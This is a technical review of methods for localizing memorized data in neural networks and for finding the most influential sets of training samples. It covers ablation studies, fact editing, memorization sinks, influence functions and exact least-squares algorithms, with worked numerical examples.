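The early evidence for specificity came from images with wrong labels. A network can reproduce a randomly chosen wrong label only by memorizing it, so these images make convenient test cases. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini et al.) used a network trained on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels on 10% of the training images. For each of 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled images, the team switched off the neuron or channel that a gradient score ranked highest, then the next, until the prediction changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. Switching them off also did less harm to predictions on the rest of the training set when the image was mislabeled.

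The gradient score favored neurons that mattered to the chosen image but not to a random batch of others, so the scoring itself produced some of the specificity. That is true of both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them. Another possible explanation is that predictions for mislabeled images are easy to flip because what the network learned from the other images favors the correct label. Five neurons might then be enough to change the prediction without holding everything the network memorized about the image.

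Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built two benchmarks for methods that locate memorized data in language models. In the injection benchmark, they fine-tuned only a random 0.1% or 1% of the weight vectors in certain layers until the model had memorized a new sentence. Each vector belongs to one neuron, and the methods had to find the neurons whose vectors had been fine-tuned. Hard Concrete, which learns a mask over all neurons at once, did best of the five methods. When 0.1% of the vectors were fine-tuned, the top 0.5% of its ranking contained more than 80% of the correct neurons in three of four models. However, at least four-fifths of the neurons in that top 0.5% were wrong, because it is five times as large as the correct set.

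The injection benchmark can't show whether ordinary training stores a text in a small set of neurons, because Chang and colleagues put it there themselves. Their deletion benchmark uses texts that the models had already memorized, such as mailing addresses, poems and Bible verses. They switch off the neurons found for one text and measure how much less accurately the model reproduces that text and the others. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after switching off 0.5% of the neurons.

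| Model | Hard Concrete, target text | Hard Concrete, other texts | Integrated gradients, target text | Integrated gradients, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | −57.1 | −4.8 | −40.8 | −3.4 |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | −53.2 | −10.5 | −30.3 | −2.1 |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | −57.7 | −14.7 | −32.3 | −4.9 |

Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the score by at most half a point. The selected neurons therefore matter much more to the target than to the other texts, but the method that erased the most also did the most damage to other texts. The damaged texts were often related to the target. With Hard Concrete, removing the neurons for one mailing address also hurt other addresses, and there was some confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method was imprecise or the model uses the same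 neurons for related texts.

Later work suggests that the sharing is real, at least for ordinary prose. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a language model on 20,000 short stories plus 100 more that appeared 128 times each. In a second version of the data, each of the 100 repeated stories had a random string of tokens attached. Integrated gradients found neurons whose removal erased the random strings with little harm to the model, but it was much less effective on the natural stories. A pruning method also did more harm to the model when applied to the natural stories than to the random strings. A wrong label on an image, like a random string, has little in common with the rest of what the network has to learn, which may be why memorized images looked so easy to localize.

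Ghosal and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent does not converge to the solution that keeps memorized and general knowledge separate. The proof relies on gradient descent's tendency to find minimum-norm solutions. A linear model with three weights can illustrate this tendency. Suppose an ordinary sample has features (1, 1, 0) and label 2, and the sample to be memorized has features (1, 0, 1) and label 4. If the weights start at zero and the model is trained only on the ordinary sample, it reaches the weights (1, 1, 0) and predicts 1 for the sample to be memorized.

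With the memorized sample added, gradient descent from zero reaches the weights (2, 0, 2), whose sum of squares is 8. Keeping the first two weights and setting the third to 3 would also fit the sample, but (1, 1, 3) has a larger sum of squares, 11. Only the memorized sample uses the third weight. Deleting that weight lowers its prediction from 4 to 2, which is still above the 1 predicted by a model trained without the sample. The difference comes from the change in the first weight, and deleting that weight too would lower the ordinary sample's prediction from 2 to 0.

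### Several subsets that pass the same test

For uniqueness, consider a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that has to detect whether exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons,

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

and it answers yes if $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$ is greater than 0.5. Of the 16 subsets of neurons, six give the right answer for all four inputs when the other neurons are off. Two of these are minimal, $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_3, h_4\}$. They have no neuron in common and they work differently. The neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ compare the inputs, while $h_3$ counts them and $h_4$ corrects the count when both are 1.

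An ablation test can easily mislead here. Switching off $h_4$ alone makes the network output yes for (1, 1), which suggests that $h_4$ is part of where the behavior is stored. But switching off $h_3$ as well restores the correct output, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ together are sufficient.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish necessary circuits from sets that break the behavior when removed from the full network, as $\{h_4\}$ does. A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so removing it disrupts all of them. In the example, $\{h_1, h_4\}$, $\{h_1, h_3\}$, $\{h_2, h_3\}$ and $\{h_2, h_4\}$ are all necessary circuits, so even this strict criterion doesn't identify a single place where the behavior is stored.

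Trying all subsets is possible with four neurons but not with thousands. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient or necessary circuit of limited size is NP-hard, as is finding a small set of neurons to ablate or patch. These problems remain hard even in shallow networks. They also ruled out five kinds of approximation for the smallest circuit.

Checking whether a circuit is sufficient for one given input is quick. Finding such a circuit is NP-complete, so one can translate the search into a logical formula and use existing solvers, which often do well in practice. If the circuit has to agree with the network on every possible input, the problem becomes $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in complexity helps explain why some circuits look faithful on a test dataset but fail outside it. Their proofs rely on NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness,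 not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

One can quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient for the given input and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to the circuit. A simple way is to remove neurons until the behavior breaks, then put the last one back. In the example, removing $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes no answer and removing $h_3$ next does, so the circuit is $\{h_3, h_4\}$. But if one starts with $h_4$, the behavior breaks at once and the circuit is the whole network. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, the edge-by-edge search described earlier, is suited to finding such circuits. That would explain circuits with superfluous parts and results that vary with the task and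 the settings.

Some redundancy appears only after an ablation. Suppose one neuron passes on a positive input, $a = x$, and a backup neuron supplies whatever is missing, $b = \max(0, x - a)$, with $a + b$ as the output. In a normal run, $b$ is 0 and $a$ supplies the entire output. Ablating $a$ raises $b$ to $x$ and leaves the output unchanged, so $a$ appears to have no influence. Two neurons that combine through OR give the same ablation results, and only the recorded activations show that $b$ is normally 0.

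One can check for compensation in a suspected group of neurons by removing each subset up to a given size in turn and testing whether the output is preserved. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this is hard in general but manageable for small groups. Testing every subset of twenty neurons takes about a million runs.

Maini and colleagues found evidence of redundancy in trained image networks. They reset one layer to its starting values and retrained it on only the correctly labeled images, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again assigned nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, even though the layer was retrained without those images. The other layers must have contained enough information to reproduce the wrong labels. If a layer fails this test, the other layers may still contain that information, because the retrained layer may have settled on a different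 solution. The result is evidence against the idea that the network stores the wrong labels in any one of the layers that pass, though it doesn't show spontaneous compensation, since the test involves retraining.

Chang and colleagues found signs of redundancy in language models. One of their five methods switches off each neuron separately and ranks the neurons by the effect. It did worse than methods that learn to mask many neurons together, so the individual effects did not reliably predict the joint effect. In GPT2-XL, switching off 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers erased more of the target text than switching off the same number in any single layer except the first, where the removal also badly damaged the other texts.

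### Locating a fact and editing it

If a model stored each fact in a particular layer, that layer should be the best place to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, can recall. The paper located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Causal tracing adds random noise to the words naming the subject, restores the original activations in a few neighboring layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. In a prompt about the location of the Space Needle, the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

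To change a fact, they used ROME, an editing method that modifies one weight matrix in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured success by the rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

Edits at a layer were generally no more successful for the facts that tracing locates there, though they should be if tracing shows where facts are stored. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

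Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little left to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. Across these variants, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most useful when the goal was to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, a task designed to resemble tracing.

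Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the information that the next one receives, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. If so, tracing may correctly show where information passes during a run but be a poor guide to where an edit works best. For example, a fact could be stored in layer 18 but be easiest to overwrite in layer 6. By the same reasoning, a successful edit is not evidence that the edited weights held the fact, which is a problem for the many studies that confirm a location by editing it.

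Hase and colleagues acknowledge most of the result's limits. They used short English prompts about simple facts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters. Causal tracing had also helped identify the last token of the subject as important, and ROME works better on average when it edits that token's representation than when it edits another token's. So localization did help in choosing which token to edit, though not which layer.

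Localization has a better record in unlearning. For example, the channels DEL selected worked better than random channels from the same layers. Ghosal and colleagues credit localization with some success at removing personal information and memorized text with a distinctive trigger from language models. For the latter, they cite *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), which studied the small model GPT-Neo 125M. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* found that most earlier strategies, including those of Maini's and Chang's teams, trade speed against effectiveness. Its new unlearning method, Balanced Subnet, did better on several measures and with different ways of training the model.

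These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, probably because the units differ in size. Hase and colleagues compared whole layers, whereas DEL and the methods in Chang's benchmarks choose neurons or channels within layers. Another possible explanation is that erasing a memory requires finding every part of it, while overwriting it takes only one well-placed change, but tracing was no more useful for erasing facts than for replacing them.

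### Choosing the location during training

One can try to control where a network stores memorized data during training, instead of searching for it afterwards. Example-tied dropout, which Maini's team developed, keeps some neurons in each layer always on. It gives each training image a few of the remaining neurons, which are on only when the network trains on that image. After training, one switches off these image-specific neurons. The table shows accuracy before and after this step when 10% of the training images have wrong labels. For the mislabeled images, accuracy means reproducing the wrong label.

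| Dataset | Mislabeled images | Correctly labeled images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

The wrong labels nearly disappear and accuracy on new images rises slightly, but accuracy on correctly labeled training images falls, by about 9 points for CIFAR-10. Most of the images that the network newly misclassified were ambiguous, unusual or mislabeled in the original dataset, so it had probably memorized them as well.

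Gradient routing (Cloud et al., 2024) controls which parameters each training sample can update. Ghosal and colleagues tested a version of it on their story data. Repeated stories updated only a set of memorization neurons, and all other stories updated only the remaining, general neurons. Even with all its neurons on, the model predicted new stories clearly worse than a normally trained model did. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to the lack of shared neurons that learn from every story.

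Switching off the memorization neurons made the predictions even worse, and increasingly so as training went on, because these neurons also contribute to the output for ordinary stories and the general neurons adapt to that contribution. If the correct output is 2 and the memorization neurons supply 0.5, the general neurons are trained to supply 1.5, so the output falls to 1.5 when the memorization neurons are switched off. Even when the designers know exactly which neurons a memorized text was allowed to change, deleting those neurons therefore does not produce the model that would have existed without the text.

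Memorization sinks, Ghosal and colleagues' proposed alternative, apply example-tied dropout to language models. In their main experiment, 70% of the neurons in the relevant layers learned from every story, and the other 30% formed a pool of sinks. Each story's identification number determined which 30% of the pool was on for that story. The shared neurons could learn from repeated stories, but they could not rely on any particular sink because most sinks were off at any given time. Information specific to one story tended to accumulate in its sinks, where fewer updates from other stories overwrote it.

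With the sinks off, the model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. In larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. A good deal of memorization remains, and Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether an attacker could still extract the text.

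The method also needs a way to recognize repetitions of the same text. It still worked when up to 10% of the identification numbers were wrong, but it isolated memorization less well when 50% were wrong. It harmed general performance more in smaller models.

Different stories share sinks. If each story uses a random 30% of the pool, switching off one story's sinks also switches off about 30% of any other story's sinks. The experiments remove the whole pool at once, so they separate memorized text in general from the rest of the model's knowledge, but they do not show that one could delete a single story and keep the others.

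Weight-sparse training instead forces most of a model's weights to be zero, which leaves fewer connections to examine. Barez and colleagues list it among the methods that make a model interpretable by design. But sparsity does not by itself separate memorized data from general knowledge. In a comparison by Maini and colleagues, a network with only 40% of its parameters still fitted 99.8% of the mislabeled images. A much sparser network might lack the capacity to memorize so much, but it could also do the task less well.

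Researchers differ in how much of a model they hope to explain. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from pragmatic interpretability, which seeks interventions that help with particular safety tasks. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the most important failures, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

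## Training samples whose joint removal changes the model most

The model that would have existed without a certain text is also the standard for measuring the influence of training samples. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters trained on all $n$ samples, and $\hat\theta_{-S}$ the parameters trained without the samples in $S$. The influence of $S$ on a target $\varphi$, a number that depends on the parameters, is

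$$I(S) = \varphi(\hat\theta) - \varphi(\hat\theta_{-S}).$$

The target can be a regression coefficient, the prediction for one patient, the loss on a test set or the activation of a single neuron. If the target is the probability that the model labels sample $i$ correctly, the influence of $i$ alone is its memorization score.

The most influential set of size $k$ is the set whose removal lowers the target most:

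$$S_k^{\max} = \arg\max_{|S|=k} I(S).$$

Finding the set whose removal raises the target most requires a second search, which often gives quite different samples.

### The influence function

Measuring the influence of every sample directly takes $n$ training runs. An influence function replaces them with a derivative. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. Suppose sample $z$ receives a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in training:

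$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on $z$ at $\hat\theta$, and $H$ the Hessian of the average loss. The gradient of the average loss is zero at $\hat\theta$, and moving the parameters by a small step $\Delta$ changes it to about $H\Delta$. The extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$ adds about $\epsilon g$. The total gradient must be zero at the new minimum, so $H\Delta + \epsilon g = 0$ and $\Delta = -\epsilon H^{-1}g$. The influence function is the rate of change of the parameters with respect to $\epsilon$, which is $-H^{-1}g$.

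In ordinary training every sample has weight $1/n$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. This gives

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac1n H^{-1}g, \qquad I(z) \approx -\frac1n\, \nabla\varphi^\top H^{-1} g.$$

A sample gets a high score if the model fits it badly, which makes its gradient $g$ large, and if moving the parameters along $g$ barely raises the loss on the other samples, which makes $H^{-1}$ large in that direction.

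The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), that training has reached that point, and that the rate of change at $\epsilon = 0$ still holds at $\epsilon = -1/n$. Neural networks generally violate the assumptions that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its lowest point, and networks that fit their data exactly have further problems.

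For each target, Koh and Liang solve for the vector $H^{-1}\nabla\varphi$ without computing $H^{-1}$. The solve uses products of $H$ with a vector, and each takes about as long as computing a gradient. Scoring a training sample then takes one more gradient and a dot product.

Koh and Liang used influence functions to estimate how removing a training image would change test loss, then compared the estimates with actual retraining on handwritten digits. For logistic regression trained on 55,000 images, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network whose training had not converged, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. Koh and Liang present this as evidence that the method works even when its assumptions don't hold. But the network had only 2,616 parameters for about 5,500 images, so the result doesn't cover over-parameterized models.

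Another of Koh and Liang's experiments shows why one might look for influential samples rather than parameters. They used logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to the hospital. Of the 24 children in the data, 3 had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The weights did little to reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the feature indicating that a patient was a child. But for a misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other training sample.

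### An exact formula for least squares

In a regression with one coefficient, the approximation is unnecessary. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, use an exact formula for the effect of deleting any set. For a line through the origin with slope $\hat\beta$ and residuals $r_i = y_i - \hat\beta x_i$, it is

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S} x_i^2}.$$

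The proof takes a few lines. Least squares chooses $\hat\beta$ so that $\sum x_iy_i = \hat\beta\sum x_i^2$ over all samples. For the samples in $S$, $x_iy_i = \hat\beta x_i^2 + x_ir_i$. Subtracting their terms from both sides leaves

$$\sum_{i\notin S}x_iy_i = \hat\beta\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2 - \sum_{i\in S}x_ir_i,$$

and dividing by $\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2$ gives $\hat\beta_{-S}$ on the left.

The numerator is a sum of separate contributions, one from each removed sample. The denominator depends on the whole removed set and shrinks as the set grows, so the samples' effects interact. The influence function has the same numerator, but its denominator stays fixed at $\sum_i x_i^2$ over all samples.

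For the four points A(1, 13), B(6, 7), C(6, 7) and D(4, −2), both $\sum x_iy_i$ and $\sum x_i^2$ are 89, so the slope is 1.

| Point | Residual | $x_ir_i$ | $x_i^2$ | Influence function | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.136 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 36 | 0.067 | 0.113 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 36 | 0.067 | 0.113 |
| D | −6 | −24 | 16 | −0.270 | −0.329 |

Removing B and its copy C lowers the slope by 12/17 = 0.706, more than removing any other pair. A greedy search misses this pair because it removes A first, which lowers the slope by 0.136, more than removing any other single point. It then removes B or C, for a total drop of 18/52 = 0.346. As long as one copy remains, it pulls the slope up toward 7/6. When both are gone, A and D alone determine the line, and the slope falls to 0.294.

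Adding up the influence-function scores also picks the wrong pair, with 0.202 for A and B and 0.135 for B and C. The estimate for B and C is too small by a factor of five. The exact influence is the influence-function estimate times $1 + h + h^2 + \dots$, where $h$ is the share of $\sum x_i^2$ that belongs to $S$. For B and C, $h$ is 0.81. Including the second term gives 0.286 for A and B and 0.244 for B and C, which is still the wrong order. The order becomes correct only with the third term, which gives 0.321 for A and B and 0.332 for B and C.

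### Finding the best set by repeated ranking

The exact formula also makes it possible to find the most influential set without trying every candidate. Write $w_i = x_ir_i$, $c_i = x_i^2$ and $T = \sum_i c_i$. A set has an influence greater than some guess $\eta$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i\in S}(w_i + \eta c_i) > \eta T.$$

The left side is now a plain sum, so the $k$ samples with the highest $w_i + \eta c_i$ maximize it. If that maximum does not exceed $\eta T$, no set of $k$ samples has an influence above $\eta$.

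Konrad and Kuschnig turn this into an algorithm using Dinkelbach's 1967 method. The algorithm starts with $\eta = 0$ and takes the top $k$ samples. It then sets $\eta$ to their actual influence, ranks all samples again, and repeats until the set stops changing. On the four points with $k = 2$, it runs as follows.

| Round | $\eta$ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Top two | Influence |
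|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 | −24 | A, B | 0.346 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.5 | −18.5 | B, C | 0.706 |
| 3 | 0.706 | 12.7 | 31.4 | 31.4 | −12.7 | B, C | 0.706 |

B and C tie in the first round, so the algorithm can choose either. It drops A in the second round, which a greedy search could not do once it had chosen A.

On problems small enough to check every set, the algorithm found the best set in every simulated dataset, with more than 10,000 datasets for each design. With a million samples and sets of 100,000, it took less than 0.2 seconds. It usually finished in three rounds.

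This speed depends on the target being a single coefficient or a prediction proportional to one. If the regression has other variables, one first subtracts their estimated effect from $x$ and $y$. The result is then exact only if these adjustments stay fixed when samples are removed. Targets that are nonlinear or consist of several numbers may need approximations.

### Small loans and similar sentences

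Konrad and Kuschnig applied the algorithm to seven randomized trials of microcredit, small loans to people whom banks rarely serve. In two of the trials, removing one observation reverses the sign of the estimated average effect. Removing 15 is enough to reverse it in all seven trials, the smallest of which has 961 observations.

Greedy search usually came close to the maximum influence in these trials, but often with a different set of observations. In the Mongolian trial, it also fell short of the maximum when the goal was to lower the estimated effect. The best set changed abruptly at one size, and greedy search fell further and further behind because it could not undo its earlier choices. Greedy search is therefore often good enough for judging how fragile an estimate is, but less suitable for identifying the observations responsible.

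They also used 5,749 scored sentence pairs to predict how similar two sentences are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The only feature was a similarity computed from a language model's internal representations. For one very similar pair, removing the most influential 5,000 samples could raise the predicted score from 0.81 to 1.43 or lower it to 0.41. They describe this as substantial sensitivity, but 5,000 samples are 87% of the data. Pushing the score above 1 required removing 2,545 samples, or 44%, so the prediction seems fairly robust compared with the microcredit trials.

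### Is the influence excessive?

Every dataset has a most influential set, and its influence will usually look large because it is the maximum over trillions of candidates. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, therefore ask how large the maximum influence would be through random variation alone. For sets of fixed size, the maximum influence follows a Fréchet distribution if the features or residuals have heavy tails (frequent extreme values). If the tails are light, or the set grows slowly with the sample, it follows a Gumbel distribution, under which very large values are rarer.

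The test sets the suspicious samples aside and divides the rest into blocks. It finds the maximum influence in each block, fits the appropriate distribution to these maxima, corrects it for the smaller size of the blocks, and computes the probability of a value at least as large as the observed one.

| Dataset and coefficient | Samples removed | Coefficient before and after | Probability under random variation |
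|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows, head and leg length | 1 of 1,295 | 0.011 → 0.219 | below 0.001 |
| Boston Housing, crime rate | 6 of 506 | −0.108 → −0.035 | 0.001 |
| Law School, race category "Other" | 17 of 20,800 | −0.041 → −0.022 | 0.019 |
| Law School, race category "Other" | 77 of 20,800 | −0.041 → 0.112 | not excessive |
| Adult Income, "Male" | 325 of 32,561 | 0.062 → 0.099 | not excessive |

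The Law School results show that a change of sign does not prove there is a problem. Removing 77 samples reverses the sign, but a set of that size could do so by chance. The 17 samples whose removal does not change the sign are the unusual ones. The sparrow's record is probably a data-entry error, since its two measurements would fit the rest of the data if they were swapped.

The test was also applied to a disputed finding in economics, that rugged terrain has helped African economies. The Seychelles had an influence of 0.077 on this result, with a p-value below $10^{-16}$. Adding Lesotho to the removed set reduced the influence to 0.046, which is compatible with chance.

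Konrad and Kuschnig found the maximum in each block by greedy search, which may miss the true maximum. When it does, the fitted distribution lies too low and ordinary influence may look excessive. The later, faster exact algorithm could remove this problem for single coefficients.

### Leverage, amplification and cancellation

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) proves that greedy methods can fail even in linear regression and traces the failures to three causes.

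The influence function ignores leverage, which in the one-coefficient case is a sample's share $h_i$ of $\sum x_i^2$. The actual influence of a single sample is the estimate divided by $1 - h_i$. This correction is about 1% for A but 68% for B, which has a leverage of 0.40. On other data, ignoring a correction this large can rank the wrong sample first, so the influence function can fail even at $k = 1$.

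Correcting for leverage does not help with similar samples. If a dataset contains $c$ copies of a sample, each with leverage $h$, removing all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the influence of removing one. For B and C this is 6.2, and it grows without limit as $ch$ approaches 1. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. It makes clusters of near-duplicates easy to miss, because each member looks harmless.

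In cancellation, removing more samples has less effect, as with the Seychelles and Lesotho. It can happen even if each sample would lower the target when removed alone, because taking out the first changes the fit and can reverse the effect of taking out the second. (This reversal requires at least two coefficients. With one, two samples that each lower the slope always lower it further together.)

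An adaptive greedy search refits the model and recalculates all the scores after every removal. Hu and colleagues proved that this solves cancellation for pairs, provided that the most influential single sample belongs to the best pair. The four-point example does not meet this condition, so the adaptive search fails there too. In experiments, it beat the one-pass version at every set size on a regression of concrete strength, a logistic regression and a small network for handwritten digits. Hu and colleagues suspect a general trade-off between the quality of the set and the amount of computation. Konrad and Kuschnig's algorithm avoids this trade-off for single coefficients, but Hu and colleagues note that a variant of the problem in which the target depends on the removed set is NP-hard even for linear regression.

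### Retraining on random subsets

Training a neural network twice on the same data, unlike fitting a regression twice, usually produces different parameters, so the difference between a network trained with a sample and one trained without it is partly due to chance. Hu and colleagues therefore averaged over five networks.

Datamodels, which Ilyas and coauthors introduced in 2022, get both the averaging and the scores from the same training runs. One trains many networks on random subsets of the data, records each network's output on a chosen test input, and fits a linear regression

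$$\text{output}(S) \approx b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^n b_i\,\mathbf 1[i\in S],$$

where $\mathbf 1[i\in S]$ is 1 if sample $i$ was in the training subset and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $b_i$ is the sample's influence on that input.

Datamodels are fit to the results of actual retraining, but the regression has no interaction terms. When each sample has an even chance of being included, two samples get the same coefficients whether either one is enough to produce an effect (OR) or both are needed (AND). The same is true of Shapley values.

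The usual test for the faster methods, the linear datamodeling score, has a similar bias. It adds up a method's influence estimates over each random subset of the training samples and measures how well the sums predict the outputs of networks retrained on those subsets. Hu and colleagues ask whether a high score shows that a method is good or only that it fits the assumption that influences add up. That assumption fails most when a whole cluster of similar samples is removed, and random subsets rarely omit a whole cluster.

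### TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC

TRAK approximates datamodels with only a few trained networks. It treats each network as linear in its parameters near their final values, with each sample's gradient as its features. Because a gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, TRAK compresses it to a few thousand numbers by random projection. It then computes influence in this smaller space and averages over the networks. Barez and colleagues report that TRAK's quality is comparable to that of datamodels.

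TracIn instead estimates a sample's influence from the gradient steps taken during training. A step on sample $z$ with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta g$, so it changes the loss on a test sample by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{test}}^\top g$. TracIn sums the products $\eta\, g_{\text{test}}^\top g$ over several training checkpoints. It needs no Hessian, but it misses what happens between checkpoints.

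EK-FAC keeps the influence function but approximates its Hessian. It starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the part of the curvature that can be negative, and adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal so that the matrix always has an inverse. It treats the layers as independent and replaces each layer's full matrix with two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs 2 million numbers instead of a trillion. K-FAC does the same, but EK-FAC also corrects the strength of the curvature along the main directions. ASTRA, a 2025 method, starts from EK-FAC and iteratively computes a closer approximation to the true inverse.

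A better approximation of this matrix doesn't necessarily bring the estimate closer to the result of retraining. With the Gauss–Newton matrix and the added constant, the influence function is the exact derivative of the solution to a different problem, which Barez and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response. In that problem, the network gives one sample a little more weight while keeping its parameters, and its predictions on all training samples, close to their current values. This holds even if training hasn't converged. Bae and coauthors confirmed in 2022 that influence estimates match the solution of this problem well. Retraining from scratch doesn't keep the network close to the old one, so an estimate can be accurate for the local problem and still predict the result of retraining poorly.

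### Interactions in neural networks

For groups of samples, all these methods normally add up individual scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for pairs. Let $f$ be a loss on test data, $u_i = H^{-1}g_i$ the shift that belongs to sample $i$, $u_S$ the sum of these shifts over the group, and $H_f$ the Hessian of $f$. Their estimate is

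$$f(\hat\theta_{-S}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac1n\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S.$$

The first term is the ordinary influence function. The second accounts for the curvature of the test loss.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta = 2$, and its test loss, $(\theta - 3)^2$, is 1. Removing either of two near-duplicate training samples lowers $\theta$ to 1 and raises the loss by 3. Removing both lowers $\theta$ to 0 and raises the loss by 8. In a Taylor expansion of the loss around $\theta = 2$, the first-order term gives an increase of only 4, and the second-order term adds the remaining 4.

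For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that the interaction between samples $a$ and $b$ is the product $e_a\,e_b\,s_{ab}$. Here $e$ is a sample's predicted probability minus its label (0 or 1), and $s_{ab}$ measures how similar the two inputs are. Two similar samples with the same label have a positive interaction, so adding both to the training set brings diminishing returns. If their labels differ, the interaction is negative and the samples complement each other, because together they show where the boundary between the classes lies.

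This correction would not help with the four points. The target in that example is the slope, which has no curvature, so the second term is zero and the estimate for B and C remains 0.135. B and C interact because removing them changes the Hessian, which Heo and colleagues keep fixed. An earlier correction by Basu and coauthors (2020) addresses that change, but it was unstable in neural networks.

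Heo and colleagues tested their estimate against retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. For each combination, they formed 50 groups, usually of 400 samples that the model treated alike. They then retrained the model without each group and compared the predicted ranking of the groups with the actual one. For the ordinary influence function, the rank correlation was strong on handwritten digits but nearly zero on the harder combinations. The pair term gave the highest correlation in all six, with gains of up to 0.67. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as the ordinary influence function.

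The experiments use groups of similar samples because additive methods are known to do badly on them, so the gains would probably be smaller for random groups. With 50 groups, a correlation near zero also has a standard error of about 0.14. But the largest gains are well above that, and groups of similar samples are the most likely to be redundant.

### Evidence from language models

The same paper has one of the clearest tests on a large language model, although it adds samples instead of removing them. For each of seven tasks, Heo and colleagues chose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on that subset. Each figure is the average over five runs.

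| Selection method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HellaSwag (common sense) | SQuAD (reading) | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary influence function | 19.4 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| LESS (similar gradients) | 41.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| RDS+ (similar internal states) | 58.4 | 52.2 | 57.6 | 61.1 |
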